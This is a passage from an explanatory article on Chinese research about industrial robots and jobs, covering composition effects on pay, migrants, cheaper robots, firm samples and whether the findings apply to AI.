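These results are less contradictory than they look, because a company that buys robots can cut its prices and take customers from competitors. Suppose two firms have 1,000 workers each. One automates and grows to 1,100, while the other loses orders and shrinks to 800. Comparing adopters with non-adopters will link robots to more jobs, even though the industry has lost 100. Wang and Dong's measure assigns the industry's robots to both firms, so it can capture the jobs lost at the competitor, but it doesn't show which firm bought the robots.

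Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a factory has 60 line workers who earn 5,000 yuan a month and 40 technicians who earn 9,000, for an average of 6,600 yuan. If 20 line workers leave, the average rises to 7,000. A survey of the factory would show a 6% increase but miss the earnings those 20 workers lost. The surveyed companies with robots did have fewer production workers in their workforce, which may explain some of their 15.7% pay advantage. They may also have paid better before they bought robots, although the study used an instrumental variable to reduce that problem.

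The result for migrants is harder to reconcile with the household survey, because both compare cities. The findings may differ because migrants choose where to go, and a city's expanding factories both install robots and attract job seekers. Wei, Zhang and Du also found that middle-aged, low-skilled men in routine work lost out. In the household survey, too, the losses fell mainly on less educated people, and men and older workers did worse. People in cities more exposed to robots took more technical training but were also more likely to retire early.

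Studies disagree more directly about the effects of cheaper robots. A study in *Management World*, summarized by Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics, found that cheaper robots let firms lower their prices, sell more and hire more people. Production-line jobs fell, but technical and sales jobs grew, and provincial employment rates rose. But research described in the Philadelphia Fed's *How the Policy-Induced Price of Industrial Robots Affects Labor Shares* found that when automation equipment became cheaper, Chinese firms that automate used more of it and less labor. Whether a firm uses more or less labor probably depends on how much more it can sell after cutting its prices, which varies between industries and over time.

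Wang and Dong's first paper used listed companies, which are also unrepresentative of Chinese manufacturers. They are larger on average, and many belong to the state, which often protects its employees from layoffs. Tian, Shi and Liu found that robots did more to make labor costs flexible at private firms, so a sample with many state firms might understate the national effect. Leaving out small workshops that can't afford robots would have the opposite effect. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem in *The Rise of Robots in China* by using a survey that represents the whole manufacturing sector and includes direct questions about firms' robots. In Chinese survey data, the share of firms with robots on their production lines rose from 2% in 2008 to 13% in 2017. Most firms that are assigned some robot exposure based on an industry average therefore had no robots.

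### Do the results apply to AI?

In the abstract of their 2023 paper on tasks, Wang and Dong suggest that their approach can help China develop its labor market "in the AI era". Wang has made no other known public statement about AI.

The robots in these studies mostly repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, so economists expect them to replace routine work and leave the rest. AI that learns from examples can take on tasks whose steps nobody has written down, such as drafting a report or answering a customer. Bookkeepers and welders both do routine work. Lawyers were safe from factory robots but may not be safe from AI. Studying jobs by their tasks works reasonably well for AI too, but the 0.18% figure and the expectation that jobs at the top will grow don't apply to it.

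Recent Chinese research doesn't settle this, because some of it studies AI through robot counts. Guo Han and Feng Xingyuan (2026), in *Wages and Labour in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, combined the robot federation's figures with a survey of household finances. They found that "intelligent robots" reduced labor income and participation in work but raised the wage rate. Both can happen at once, since someone who goes from 200 hours a month at 20 yuan to 170 hours at 22 yuan earns a higher hourly wage but 260 yuan less a month. They also found that the income gap widened, more so in services, and that workers changed occupations and industries and had less secure jobs. But these are effects of robots, and a company that gives its office staff a chatbot would not appear in the data.

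The Philadelphia Fed's account suggests that automation has not done more damage to Chinese workers' incomes mainly because few firms have automated so far. Progress in AI could lead more firms to automate by making robots useful in factories where they can't yet do the work.
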